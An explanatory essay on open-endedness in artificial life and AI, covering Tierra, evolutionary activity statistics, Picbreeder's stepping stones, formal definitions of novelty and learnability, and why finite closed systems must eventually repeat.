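# Open-endedness: whether discovery can go on without limit, and what that means for the limits of intelligence

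## What is open-endedness, and where does the idea come from?

Open-endedness is the capacity of a process to keep producing new and meaningful things. The usual examples are biological evolution and human culture, including science. Researchers use the word "artifact" for anything such a process produces, whether it is an organism, a theorem or a machine. The term "open-endedness" comes mainly from artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems, mostly in computers, to study life in general. For years it appeared there only in the phrase "open-ended evolution". AI researchers adopted it later because a machine with this capacity could keep making discoveries that nobody had asked for.

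The field grew out of the puzzle of why evolution keeps producing new things in nature but stalls in software. Life has existed on Earth for well over three billion years, and new forms still appear. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, cite an estimate of about a trillion species of microbe alone and point out that, as far as anyone knows, the mechanisms behind this variety still operate. Programmers have copied those mechanisms into software since at least the 1960s. The software is useful, but according to Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, most such programs run for perhaps a couple of days before they converge on a solution or get stuck, and even the ones built for variety soon run out of new things to find.

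### How an evolutionary algorithm works, and why it stops

The software in question is the evolutionary algorithm, a program that copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps some of them by a stated rule. Suppose an engineer wants a simulated two-legged robot to walk, and a list of numbers sets how the robot moves its legs. The program then goes through a cycle:

1. It fills a population with, say, 150 random lists.
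2. It runs a robot from each list and scores the result with a fitness function, which here could be the distance the robot covers before it falls.
3. It selects the better scorers as parents and deletes most of the rest.
4. It copies the parents with small random changes, sometimes mixing two of them, and returns to step 2 with the offspring.

After enough rounds, the robots usually walk farther, but then the program stops finding anything new. The simplest reason is that a robot has reached the maximum score, so no variant can beat it. The program can also stall far below that score. If every small change to the current best design lowers its score, the program discards each variant, including one that might have led to a better design after ten more changes. Engineers call this a local optimum.

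*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses the woven finger trap, a toy, to show how an objective can mislead a search. Pulling the fingers apart, the direct way to the goal, tightens the trap. To escape, you first have to push them together, which looks like a step backwards. A search whose fitness function rewarded distance between the fingers would never find this solution. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive, and they expect the problem to get worse with more ambitious goals, because the harder the goal, the less anyone knows about which intermediate steps to reward.

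### Tierra and the artificial-life years

One response was to remove the goal. Thomas Ray, an ecologist then at the University of Delaware, thought that simulations with preset genes and preset fitness functions were "dead ended, not alive". In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) described an alternative called Tierra, Spanish for Earth. A creature in Tierra is a short computer program that copies itself. Ray wrote the ancestor by hand, with 80 instructions that let it copy itself and do nothing else, and placed it in a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time. When they filled about 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper began deleting creatures, generally the oldest first, though creatures whose code kept producing errors moved up the queue. Random changes flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500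 instructions copied. Nothing in the system scored the creatures, and a creature's line continued if it copied itself before the reaper deleted it.

Tierra became famous for the parasites and other creatures that evolved from the ancestor, none of which Ray had designed. The ancestor found its own beginning and end by looking for marker patterns in its code. A single flipped bit could turn a marker in the middle into a copy of the end marker. The creature would then measure itself as 45 instructions long and produce a daughter of that length, which lacked the copying routine. The daughter could not reproduce on its own, but Tierra let creatures execute one another's code, so it could reproduce as a parasite by running a neighbor's copying routine. Such parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Creatures of 79 instructions that resisted the parasites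 then appeared, followed by parasites that got around the resistance. Hyper-parasites captured a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves. Later, creatures that could reproduce only in groups evolved, and so did cheats that invaded the groups.

In 1991 he described the result as open-ended evolution. That was reasonable at the time, but longer experience did not support it. Russell Standish wrote in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2003) that Tierra and a similar system, Avida, produce a rich diversity of organisms at first "yet ultimately peter out". They reached a plateau, where a system still runs but produces little or nothing new, so removing the fixed goal had delayed the stop but not prevented it.

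Mark Bedau, a philosopher at Reed College, did the most to turn this disappointment into a stated scientific problem. Starting in 1992, he and the physicist Norman Packard developed statistics to measure how many innovations enter an evolving system and persist. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998), Bedau, Snyder and Packard applied these statistics to Echo, an artificial ecosystem by the computer scientist John Holland, and to the fossil record, including one catalog of 7,111 families of organisms. Diversity kept growing over the long run in the fossil record but stayed bounded in Echo at every setting they tried. They acknowledged that some of the growth may be an artifact of sampling, because recent rocks yield more fossils. Still, they suspected that no artificial system of the time matched the biosphere, and they ranked building one that did among the field's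 "very highest priorities".

Two years later, in *Open Problems in Artificial Life* (2000), Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues set out fourteen challenges, modelled on David Hilbert's 1900 list of problems in mathematics. The sixth was to determine what is inevitable in the open-ended evolution of life. Under it, they raised the open question of whether digital systems have the same potential for innovation as physical ones.

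### From artificial life to AI

Few people outside the field had noticed open-endedness. In 2017, Stanley, Lehman and Soros, three researchers in evolutionary computation, tried to change that with an essay whose subtitle called it "the last grand challenge you've never heard of". They asked readers to look at life on Earth as a programmer would, as a single run of one algorithm that has produced all of nature and has not finished.

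The essay argued that existing programs, including those that reward novelty instead of progress, are limited because they search a space whose contents the programmer has fixed. A maze has only so many places to go, and there are only so many ways to walk "before it just starts being silly". In nature, however, solutions create new problems. Trees were one solution to the problem of survival, and they made possible the giraffe's quite different way of life. On this view, an open-ended system has to generate new problems as well as solutions. Soros and Stanley had already proposed similar conditions in 2014. Individuals must pass some nontrivial test before they reproduce, new individuals must create new ways of passing it, individuals must themselves decide how they interact with the world, and their possible size and complexity must have no upper bound in principle.

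Stanley and colleagues were hopeful about building such a system because a process that produces brains may be simpler to program than a brain. That is plausible, but it was a hunch, and their own survey of the field gave it little support. Alastair Channon's artificial world, Geb, had passed the top grade of Bedau's statistical test, but observers saw little more than creatures learning to chase each other. Either the test was too easy or it measured the wrong thing, and the essay did not resolve which.

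By then the idea was spreading beyond evolution. Packard and colleagues explained in 2019 that they now spoke of open-endedness "in any form", since a process can be endlessly creative without being Darwinian or even biological. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, had already argued that machine learning's most ambitious problems and open-ended evolution faced the same obstacle. In 2020 Stanley left academia to lead an open-endedness team at OpenAI. That year *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) described searches that might design new neural networks, new learning algorithms or, at the most ambitious, general AI, and discussed whether anyone could predict or control what such a search would create. In 2022 ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, hosted a workshop on open-ended learning.

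In this literature, "open-endedness" has a more ambitious meaning than it did in Ray's day. It describes AI systems meant to improve themselves, or to do science by choosing their own questions as well as answering them. By 2025 Stanley had moved to Lila Sciences, a company that builds AI for scientific research. The older style of experiment also continues, now with agents built on large language models, the networks behind chatbots. *TerraLingua* (2026) studies communities of these agents and gives them no objectives in advance.

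### Stepping stones

Stanley and Lehman became widely known for an argument about stepping stones, artifacts that make a later artifact reachable, often without resembling it. The argument began with Picbreeder, a website that Stanley and his students created for breeding pictures. The site showed 15 variations on an image, the visitor picked an appealing one, and the program produced 15 mutated offspring. Visitors could also continue from an image that somebody else had published. Quanta Magazine (2019) reported that in 2007 Stanley was trying to breed more alien faces from an existing one when the eyes moved down and became the wheels of a race car. If he had been looking for a car, he would never have started from an alien face. In his slides for *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley reports that most of the site's best images have a similar history.

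Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested this in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*. They used six images that Picbreeder visitors had already bred as targets for an automated search. The search ran Picbreeder's own algorithm with a fitness function that measured likeness to the target. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with a population of 150 instead of Picbreeder's 15.

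| Target image | Generations in the original discovery | Automated runs that reached it (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The algorithm could produce a skull, because it had done so once, but it failed when the skull was the goal. This is because the skull's ancestors resemble a crescent, a donut and a dish, and a measure of likeness to skulls gives such pictures no credit. A better measure would have penalized them more. Even in the successful runs, the underlying networks for the two simplest images were two to four times larger than the originals.

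Stanley and Lehman's book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* extends the lesson to education, research funding and invention. Early computers, for example, depended on the vacuum tube, but the engineers who developed it were working on radio and telephony. An institute founded in 1900 to build a computer would have had no reason to fund them.

The experiment shows clearly that resemblance to a distant goal can be a bad guide to the next step, but its comparison with Picbreeder is uneven. Visitors to Picbreeder published almost 10,000 images in seven years, and any striking one counted as a discovery, whereas each automated run had to produce one particular picture. Woolley and Stanley concede that the skull turned up only once, and reply that the achievement to explain is the steady supply of interesting images of whatever kind. That is fair, but it limits the claim to saying that searching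 without a target is a better way to find something remarkable than to find a particular thing. Human taste also guided Picbreeder's search, since visitors chose the parents at every step. And direct search often does reach modest goals, like the crescent. The experiment therefore supports a claim only about ambitious goals whose intermediate steps nobody can yet recognize. That claim matters here because a process that runs for a very long time will depend on many such steps.

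### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When someone says that discovery has no end, they may be answering any of three questions:

- Is the possibility space unlimited? The possibility space is the set of all artifacts a system could produce, whether or not it ever will.
- Can any process keep reaching new parts of that space?
- Do the things it finds keep being worth what they cost to find?

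The set of all possible books shows how different these are. If a book is any string of letters and spaces, of any length, then the possibility space is unlimited, since adding a letter to any book gives a longer one.

A machine that printed every possible book in order, shortest first, would have every novel and scientific treatise that anyone could write somewhere on its list. But even at a billion books a second, it would need about a hundred times the present age of the universe to get through the books of twenty characters, and it would still not have reached a single paragraph. Human writers do far better, but whether they can keep producing new kinds of work depends on facts about them, such as what they can learn and remember, and not on how many books are possible.

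Even if an author kept writing books unlike any before forever, the books might eventually stop being worth the effort. Readers may find the ten-thousandth less rewarding than the tenth, or good books may take ever longer to write and to pick out from the rest.

Real systems show the same distinctions. The number of possible patterns in Tierra's memory has about 90,000 digits, yet its creatures stopped changing in interesting ways. A model by the researcher Arend Hintze, which Packard and colleagues discuss, indefinitely generates new entities that are all different but statistically much the same.

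## How can open-endedness be defined and measured?

Hintze's model never repeats itself, yet few people would call it open-ended. A definition therefore has to separate what is new from what is merely different. According to López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, the main disagreement among researchers is whether a steady supply of novelty is enough or the system's complexity must also be able to grow without a preset limit. Recent definitions from AI mostly rely on an observer, either a person or a program, to judge what is new. Older work in artificial life tried to avoid needing an observer by counting the organisms that persist or by listing the conditions a world needs for evolution to continue.

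### Something new, sooner or later

The shortest definition comes from *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023), which is about robots and programs that learn by pursuing goals. Under this definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, at any point, it will later produce something the observer regards as new. Sigaud and colleagues found that more than 200 machine-learning papers used the term "open-ended learning" in 2022, and that very few such papers try to define it.

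The process must therefore produce infinitely many different artifacts. If it has produced 50 so far, then by the definition a 51st must come at some point, then a 52nd, and so on without end. The proof assumes an observer who remembers everything. Someone who could remember only the last hundred pictures might find a loop of a thousand pictures new forever.

Sigaud and colleagues point out that dull processes also satisfy this definition. An agent whose goal is to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3 has a new goal every time. So does a robot that tries to travel a little faster on each attempt, with targets that approach its top speed but never reach it. One remedy they consider is an observer who accepts only what is "interestingly new". Another is to require the process to keep inventing new kinds of goal, so that the robot would have to move on from speeds to, say, stacking boxes. But they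 concede that a list of kinds of goal can be as trivial as a list of numbers. The difficulty remains that their definition relies on the observer to judge what is new without saying how.

### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to fill that gap in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). By their definition, a system is open-ended for a given observer exactly when that observer finds its artifacts, taken in order, both novel and learnable. The idea goes back to Lisa Soros's remark that an open-ended system will surprise us "in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

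The system produces artifacts X1, X2, X3 and so on. After seeing the first t of them, the observer uses a statistical model to predict some later artifact, number T. A loss function scores how wrong the prediction is, and ℓ(t, T) stands for that score. The observer has to choose the loss function before knowing anything about the system. E[...] is the average over any randomness in the artifacts. The two conditions are then:

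- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that if an observer stops learning at some point, every upcoming artifact will be followed by one that is harder for them to predict. Learnability means that if the observer keeps learning, each further artifact makes the ones still to come easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues illustrate both with a student of physics. If the student's education stopped at Newton, Maxwell's equations would be hard to foresee and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading about each advance in turn would prepare the student better for the next.

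A television that shows only random noise fails the first condition because its frames all come from one distribution. A model frozen at any moment does equally badly, on average, on every later frame. The observer can learn for a while by improving its estimate of the distribution, but there is nothing else to learn. If someone instead keeps switching the television to new channels, each with its own arbitrary distribution, every switch may bring a surprise. But earlier channels give no information about the next one, so a longer history doesn't lower the loss and learnability fails.

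### How much the two conditions let through

The simplest loss that satisfies both conditions is ℓ = T − t, the number of steps between the last artifact seen and the one to predict. It grows as the target moves further away and shrinks as the observer catches up. This loss rises without limit, but the definition doesn't require that. The loss 1 − 2^−(T−t) never reaches 1, and it passes as well:

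| Observer has seen | Loss on artifact 4 | Loss on artifact 5 | Loss on artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 artifact | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.969 |
| 2 artifacts | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.938 |
| 3 artifacts | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.875 |

The numbers rise along every row, which is novelty, and decrease down every column, which is learnability. The rises get smaller and smaller, but novelty requires only that a harder artifact exists, even if it is only slightly harder.

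Ordinary processes produce exactly these losses. One example is a lamp that a machine flips, on or off, with a probability of about 14.6% each minute. An observer who knows this probability and sees that the lamp is on can predict its state fairly well one minute ahead, less well two minutes ahead, and hardly better than a coin toss about an hour ahead. If the loss is four times the squared error of the forecast, so that a 50% forecast has a loss of 1, the average loss is 1 − 2^−(T−t). The lamp therefore meets both conditions forever, although it has only two states and the observer has nothing left to learn about how it works. A drunkard who takes one step left or right at random every second produces the other loss, T − t, if the observer guesses that he will be where he is now and the loss is the average squared distance between the guess and the truth. The drunkard also keeps reaching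 places where he has never been, so he satisfies the definition of Sigaud and colleagues too.

The novelty condition measures how fast forecasts lose accuracy. This happens when a system invents things, but also when it drifts at random and its present position is a clue to the next. The noisy television fails only because its frames are unrelated. Hughes and colleagues could answer that no sensible observer cares about a lamp, since on their account the choice of loss function expresses what the observer finds interesting. That is a fair answer, but it relies on the observer's taste to rule out the lamp, because the two inequalities don't.

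The learnability condition, however, is too strict for real systems. If a laboratory published the same paper twice by mistake, the second copy would teach its readers nothing, their loss on later papers wouldn't fall at that step, and the laboratory would no longer count as open-ended. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is strict and suggest a weaker version, which requires only that the probability of extra history failing to help stay below some small number.

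Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, raise a different objection, that an agent's behavior can stay novel and learnable without the agent getting better at anything.

### Who is watching, and for how long

Hughes and colleagues argue that whether a system is open-ended depends on who is observing it. Their example is a system that designs aircraft. It would be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, who would find the designs both novel and learnable. It would not be open-ended for a mouse, which might find the designs novel but could never grasp the principles behind them, or for a superintelligent alien that already knew everything about flight, which would understand every design but be surprised by none.

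Their example from real AI is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go after training against itself. The artifacts are the successive versions of the program. Expert players found these versions novel, because the program won with moves that professionals would rarely make, and learnable, because people who studied its play improved their results against it. An oracle who already knew the perfect strategy would find no version novel. An average player would find the versions novel earlier than an expert would, but would at some point find the play too strange to learn from.

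Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer's memory. Someone who reads Wikipedia from simple articles to hard ones will keep meeting surprises, and earlier articles will help with later ones, until the reader's memory fills up. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder, so learnability breaks down even though the encyclopedia hasn't changed.

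Any real observer can also watch for only a limited time. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended with time horizon τ if it meets the conditions up to τ, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them on every timescale. AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, had 25 billion task variants to practice on. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so its horizon is about a month. Hughes and colleagues expect novelty to level off in POET too, a program that evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, once its agents can solve every terrain the program can describe.

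The paper gives foundation models trained on a fixed dataset as an example of systems that are not open-ended. An observer who could model the dataset would eventually stop being surprised, and the models may look open-ended to people only because people forget. The two inequalities alone are not enough to support this argument, since the lamp also follows a fixed and fully known law. The argument works if the model's outputs are independent draws from one distribution, like the frames of the noisy television.

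A finite time horizon makes the definition usable, but only the version with an infinite horizon bears on whether discovery can go on without limit. The ability to keep producing surprises for a month is useful in an AI system, but it isn't evidence either way on that question.

### Counting what lasts

In the 1998 study that compared Echo with the fossil record, Bedau, Snyder and Packard assumed that an innovation that matters will persist. They measured persistence with what they called evolutionary activity statistics, so no one had to judge whether an organism was new.

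The researcher first decides what to count as a component. In Echo it was a genotype, and in the fossil record it was a family of organisms. Each component gets a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. Three numbers follow from the counters:

- Diversity is the number of components present at a given time.
- Mean activity is the sum of all their counters divided by the diversity.
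- New activity adds up only the counters that have just become high enough to suggest that the component is useful, again divided by the diversity.

To set a threshold for the counters, Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" beside each run of Echo. The shadow has the same mutation rate and the same timing of births and deaths as the real run, but which individuals reproduce and die is random. Some genotypes last a long time in the shadow by luck alone. The threshold is the age at which a counter is equally likely to come from the real run or from the shadow. In one Echo run it was about 210,000 time steps, and a genotype that lasted longer probably did so because of natural selection rather than luck alone.

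Systems fall into three classes based on these numbers. In the first, new activity is zero, as in every neutral shadow. In the second, useful innovations keep appearing but diversity stays bounded. Echo never got beyond this class. In the third, innovations keep appearing and diversity is unbounded, as was found only in the fossil record.

In Bedau's test, diversity counts as unbounded only if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, doesn't shrink towards zero. Diversity that grew as the square root of time would therefore count as bounded, even though it would eventually pass any number you could name. The test also measures accumulation and ignores turnover. A world that always held 200 species, and forever replaced them with new and better ones, would fall in the second class, although it would easily meet Sigaud and colleagues' definition.

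Maley (1999), in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, showed that a very simple system can pass a statistical test for unbounded evolution. Maley filled a grid of 256 by 256 squares with "hosts", each a fixed string of 32 ones and zeros, and released a single "parasite" whose string matched its host's in no position. Parasites spread to neighboring squares, mutated occasionally, and displaced a neighbor if their own string matched the host there at least as well. Although no parasite could ever do better than match all 32 positions, diversity and new activity both rose steadily when averaged over 50 runs. This met the statistical criteria for unbounded evolutionary activity, which no artificial system was previously known to have shown, but Maley called the success "underwhelming".

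The result has two weaknesses. Maley stopped each run when half the grid was full, arguing that even life on Earth can diversify only until it runs out of room, so the trend counts only while there is room to grow. New activity was also still lower in the model than in its neutral shadow when the runs ended, though Maley extrapolated that the two curves would cross. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the test, as does that of Geb, which also got the top grade without looking very inventive.

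The statistics also depend on the choice of components. Bedau and colleagues admitted that the statistics can't directly register a new kind of component, because someone has to define the components before counting starts. They hoped that big innovations would show up indirectly. For instance, a count of cell types would jump when multicellular life appeared. López-Díaz and colleagues are more critical, calling the choice arbitrary and adding that a component can take on a new function while its counter keeps rising as before.

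In *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022), Borg and colleagues still consider the method the best available, though they note that it can't distinguish new activity that builds on earlier advances from activity that only recombines them. *The MODES toolbox* (2018) measures change, novelty, complexity and ecological potential separately, but according to López-Díaz and colleagues, some of these measures make sense only in the Avida system. Channon's *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* combines five methods into one procedure that tests for growing complexity as well as useful novelty. Maley's grid would probably fail this test because its strings never get longer than 32 digits.

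### Conditions instead of scores

A list of necessary conditions concerns how a system is built rather than what it produces, so a researcher can check a design against it before running the system. *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley, 2014) proposes four conditions, the first of which is that individuals must pass a nontrivial test before they reproduce. Under these conditions, a program that fixes in advance all the ways to pass the test, for example, will stall.

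The test, or minimal criterion, stops the population from sliding back into trivial forms. It doesn't rank individuals against one another, because a ranking might discard a stepping stone. With such a test, evolution can't start from random individuals, because none would pass and so none would reproduce. On Earth, the first cell already had working machinery for reproduction. Evolution has to create new ways of passing the test, because no designer could write an endless series of tasks by hand. Individuals have to choose their own interactions, because an outside program that assigned them to opportunities would have to account for ones that don't exist yet. Size and complexity must have no cap, so that individuals have room to grow. Soros and Stanley accept that the size of the universe sets a limit in practice, and ask only that the way a system encodes its individuals not impose one.

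Soros and Stanley used an artificial world called Chromaria to study the condition that evolution must create new ways of passing the test. Its creatures have colored bodies, start at the center, and get one chance to "plant" themselves, which succeeds if the colors around them are close enough to their own. At first only the colored border offers good spots, but bodies stay where they plant, so every success adds colored ground on which a later creature with different colors may fit. In the control runs, creatures couldn't sense each other's bodies, and only the original border and background counted. Soros and Stanley did five runs of each version in two differently colored worlds, with 50,000 reproductions per run, and compared how widely the creatures' positions varied as they searched for a spot. The average variance was 1,273 with the condition and 380 without it in one world, and 1,579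 with it and 625 without it in the other.

The difference is large but not very surprising. The control removed the only source of new places to plant, so the creatures had little reason to go anywhere else. Variance in position measures how far they ranged during the run, not whether new behavior would still appear a million reproductions later. And a condition that is necessary in Chromaria may not be necessary in every world. Soros and Stanley present all four conditions as hypotheses and leave open whether they would be sufficient together. The list is therefore most useful for explaining why a system stalled, since a system that meets all four conditions may stall anyway.

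### Can anyone measure it at all?

All of these definitions refer to an endless future, so no experiment can run long enough to confirm that a system meets them. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that it would take forever to confirm that an agent keeps taking on new goals forever. A finite run can't show that an agent fails their definition either, since something new might still appear after any silence, however long. Observations can likewise neither confirm nor rule out that a system meets the novelty condition of Hughes and colleagues. Learnability is a little easier to test, because if people watch a system for a year and their predictions stop improving, that is evidence against it. Bedau's classes depend on what happens as time goes to infinity, so placing the fossil record in the third class requires extrapolating from some 540 million years.

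Stepney and Hickinbotham argue that an open-ended system will eventually move outside any model its observers have of it, and so outside any measure based on that model. Someone who tracked life on Earth by counting types of cell would have recorded the arrival of animals but missed the invention of writing, which added no new types of cell. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) summarizes their study of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which parasites and their hosts kept evolving new ways around each other. Stepney and Hickinbotham started with general measures of evolutionary activity, then devised special ones for the innovations they saw. They expect that every study of an open-ended system will have to do the same.

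Another worry is that the choice of observer determines whether a system counts as open-ended. AlphaGo is not open-ended to an oracle, but for a time it is to a keen amateur.

Hughes and colleagues have two replies to this last worry. First, they argue that the definition becomes objective once the observer is fixed. Whether a system is open-ended for humans is then an empirical question, which experimenters can study by testing how well people predict what the system will do next. They suggest asking people for their judgments, using language models as stand-ins for people, or training a program to predict the artifacts as they arrive. This reply is sound. Whether a plant is poisonous also depends on who eats it, and toxicologists can still study that objectively. But the claim that a system is open-ended is incomplete without a specified observer and time period.

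Their second, more speculative reply is that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if being reasonable means getting ever closer to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. Hughes and colleagues call this an open question. The reply probably helps less than it seems to, because no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. Two observers whose predictions agreed perfectly could also still disagree about which features of an artifact are worth predicting, since that depends on the loss function, which comes from the observer's interests.

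Neither reply answers Stepney and Hickinbotham's objection, and the rule that the observer must choose the loss function in advance strengthens it. The rule stops an observer from ignoring the artifacts and finding novelty in something else, but it also prevents the observer from widening the measure when the system does something nobody had thought to look for. A very general loss function might get around this. Hughes and colleagues give an alternative version of their definition in which the observer tries to compress each artifact, and the loss is the number of bits that remain. This measure would cover anything a computer can record, but it would give a scientific paper's argument no more weight than its typeface. Automatic detection therefore seems limited by a trade-off between missing the unexpected and failing to identify what matters. Adding new measures along the way is a reasonable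 way to live with that limit.

Researchers can still usefully measure open-endedness over a stated period. They can compare two systems over the same month with the same judges, or find the point at which one of them levels off. Only a proof based on how a system works, not more data, could settle whether it would continue without limit.

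## Can a finite system go on producing new things?

If a system has finitely many possible states, follows a fixed rule with no element of chance, and receives nothing from outside, it can be proved that the system must eventually repeat itself, so it cannot go on producing new things forever. This is the strongest argument for a limit on discovery, because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of what counts as new or interesting.

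### Why a closed system must repeat

Suppose a fixed rule updates a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, by computing the next row from the present one. Two cells have four possible states (00, 01, 10 and 11), three cells have eight, and w cells have 2^w. After 2^w steps there have been 2^w + 1 rows, counting the first, which is one more than the number of possible states, so at least one state must have appeared twice. The rule does the same thing after the second appearance as it did after the first, so the rows repeat in a loop forever. Physicists call the longest possible time before a repeat the Poincaré recurrence time, after the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who proved a related theorem about mechanical systems.

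A row of ten cells must repeat within 1,024 steps. For 300 cells, the limit is about 2 × 10^90 steps. A computer that had run a billion billion steps per second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10^17 seconds ago, would need about 5 × 10^54 times as long to be sure of reaching the repeat.

Most systems start to loop much sooner. López-Díaz and colleagues simulated random Boolean networks of 100 nodes, each of which is on or off and changes by a randomly chosen rule that depends on a few other nodes. Such a network has about 10^30 states. They gave a network a higher score if it settled into one lasting loop after another during a million steps. Ordinary deterministic networks scored zero because they cannot leave a loop once they enter it. The networks that scored higher all had some randomness, such as an occasional switch between two sets of rules.

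Randomness can break a loop, but it doesn't add states. A ten-cell row that changes by coin tosses may never settle down, but once it has shown all 1,024 possible patterns, only their order can be new. Order can matter a great deal, since a piano has just 88 keys and composers haven't run out of music. But people can build on a piece of music only if someone remembers it or writes it down, and that takes memory outside the piano. A system has to grow to keep reaching new states forever.

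### Borrowing novelty from outside

A small system can also be part of a larger one. In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2017) studied how such a part might go longer than its own recurrence time without repeating. They used elementary cellular automata, rows of 0s and 1s in which each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule is a list of eight digits giving the outcome for each pattern, so there are 256 possible rules.

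One row served as the "organism" and, in most versions, another as its "environment". Unlike an ordinary automaton, the organism could change its rule at every step. Adams and colleagues called it open-ended if it met two conditions:

- Unbounded evolution: the organism's sequence of states, or its sequence of rules, takes more than 2^w steps to repeat, where w is the organism's width.
- Innovation: no fixed rule could have produced the organism's sequence of states from any starting row of the same width.

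The second condition excludes cases where part of a larger automaton looks endlessly varied only because it keeps receiving new values from its neighbors, while the rule never changes.

They tried three ways of changing the rule. In the state-dependent version, the program flipped the digit in the organism's rule for each three-cell pattern that occurred in the organism and was at least as common there as in the environment. In the environment-driven version, the environment was always eight cells wide, and its eight digits became the organism's next rule. In the random version, each digit of the rule had a 50% chance of flipping at every step. The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that were open-ended.

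| Organism width | State-dependent, environment equally wide | State-dependent, environment 2.5 times as wide | Environment-driven | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.70 | 0.00047 |

Fixed rules never produced open-ended runs, and at a width of eight, neither did the environment-driven or random versions. Adams and colleagues concluded that state-dependence was the only mechanism that scaled, meaning that a larger organism or environment could yield more open-ended runs without a redesign of how the rule changes. They connect this to biology, where the proteins a cell has already made help determine which genes it switches on next.

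The evidence for scaling is thin. It covers only five widths, the figures for environments as wide as the organism fluctuate, and those for the widest environments decline from 28% to 5%. The environment-driven version was also at a disadvantage, because its design tied it to eight cells however wide the organism became. The evidence that environment width matters is more convincing. For an organism of any given width, a wider environment produced more open-ended runs, and an environment half as wide as the organism produced none.

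In a follow-up, *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata*, Adams (2021) let two rows of three cells both change their rules. Open-ended behavior appeared when the program randomly picked, at each step, which row's state would determine the rule. But the runs lasted only 16 steps, and a row counted as unbounded if it went more than eight without repeating, which can easily happen by chance. Rows of three cells also can't show whether a mechanism scales.

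In all of this work, an organism of seven cells only has to run for more than 128 steps without its sequence of states repeating to count as "unbounded". Since it has only 128 possible states, any longer sequence must reuse old states in a new order. The organism and its environment together are also finite. In the state-dependent version with an equally wide environment, 22 binary digits describe everything that changes (seven for the organism, eight for its rule and seven for the environment), so the whole system must repeat within 2^22 steps, or about four million. Adams and colleagues accept this, and say that only a part of a system can be open-ended in their sense. The experiment shows how a part can draw novelty from its surroundings, but it can't show that novelty never ends unless those surroundings are infinite or keep growing.

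### How much can the physical world store and compute?

The recurrence argument applies to real things only if they have finitely many states. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a bound that implies they do. If an object has total energy E, including the energy of its mass, and fits inside a sphere of radius R, its entropy can't exceed 2πER/ħc, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Entropy here measures how many arrangements an object could be in, and so how much information it can store. For one kilogram inside a sphere of radius one meter, the bound is about 2.6 × 10^43 bits.

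Bekenstein argued for the bound by imagining an object lowered into a black hole. If the object held more entropy than the bound allows, the hole would gain less entropy than the object took with it, and total entropy would fall, violating the second law of thermodynamics. In *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, Bekenstein (2008) wrote that nobody still disputed the bound for complete, isolated objects with weak gravity. He argued that supposed counterexamples leave out part of the energy, such as the mass of the walls that hold the light in a box. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) is more cautious and calls the bound a conjecture. It points out that some definitions of the energy produce many counterexamples, while counting the energy of the complete system makes the radius hard to define. Bekenstein also warned that the bound may fail for large pieces of the universe, because they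 aren't complete systems. The bound therefore supports the recurrence argument better for a sealed box than for the world as a whole.

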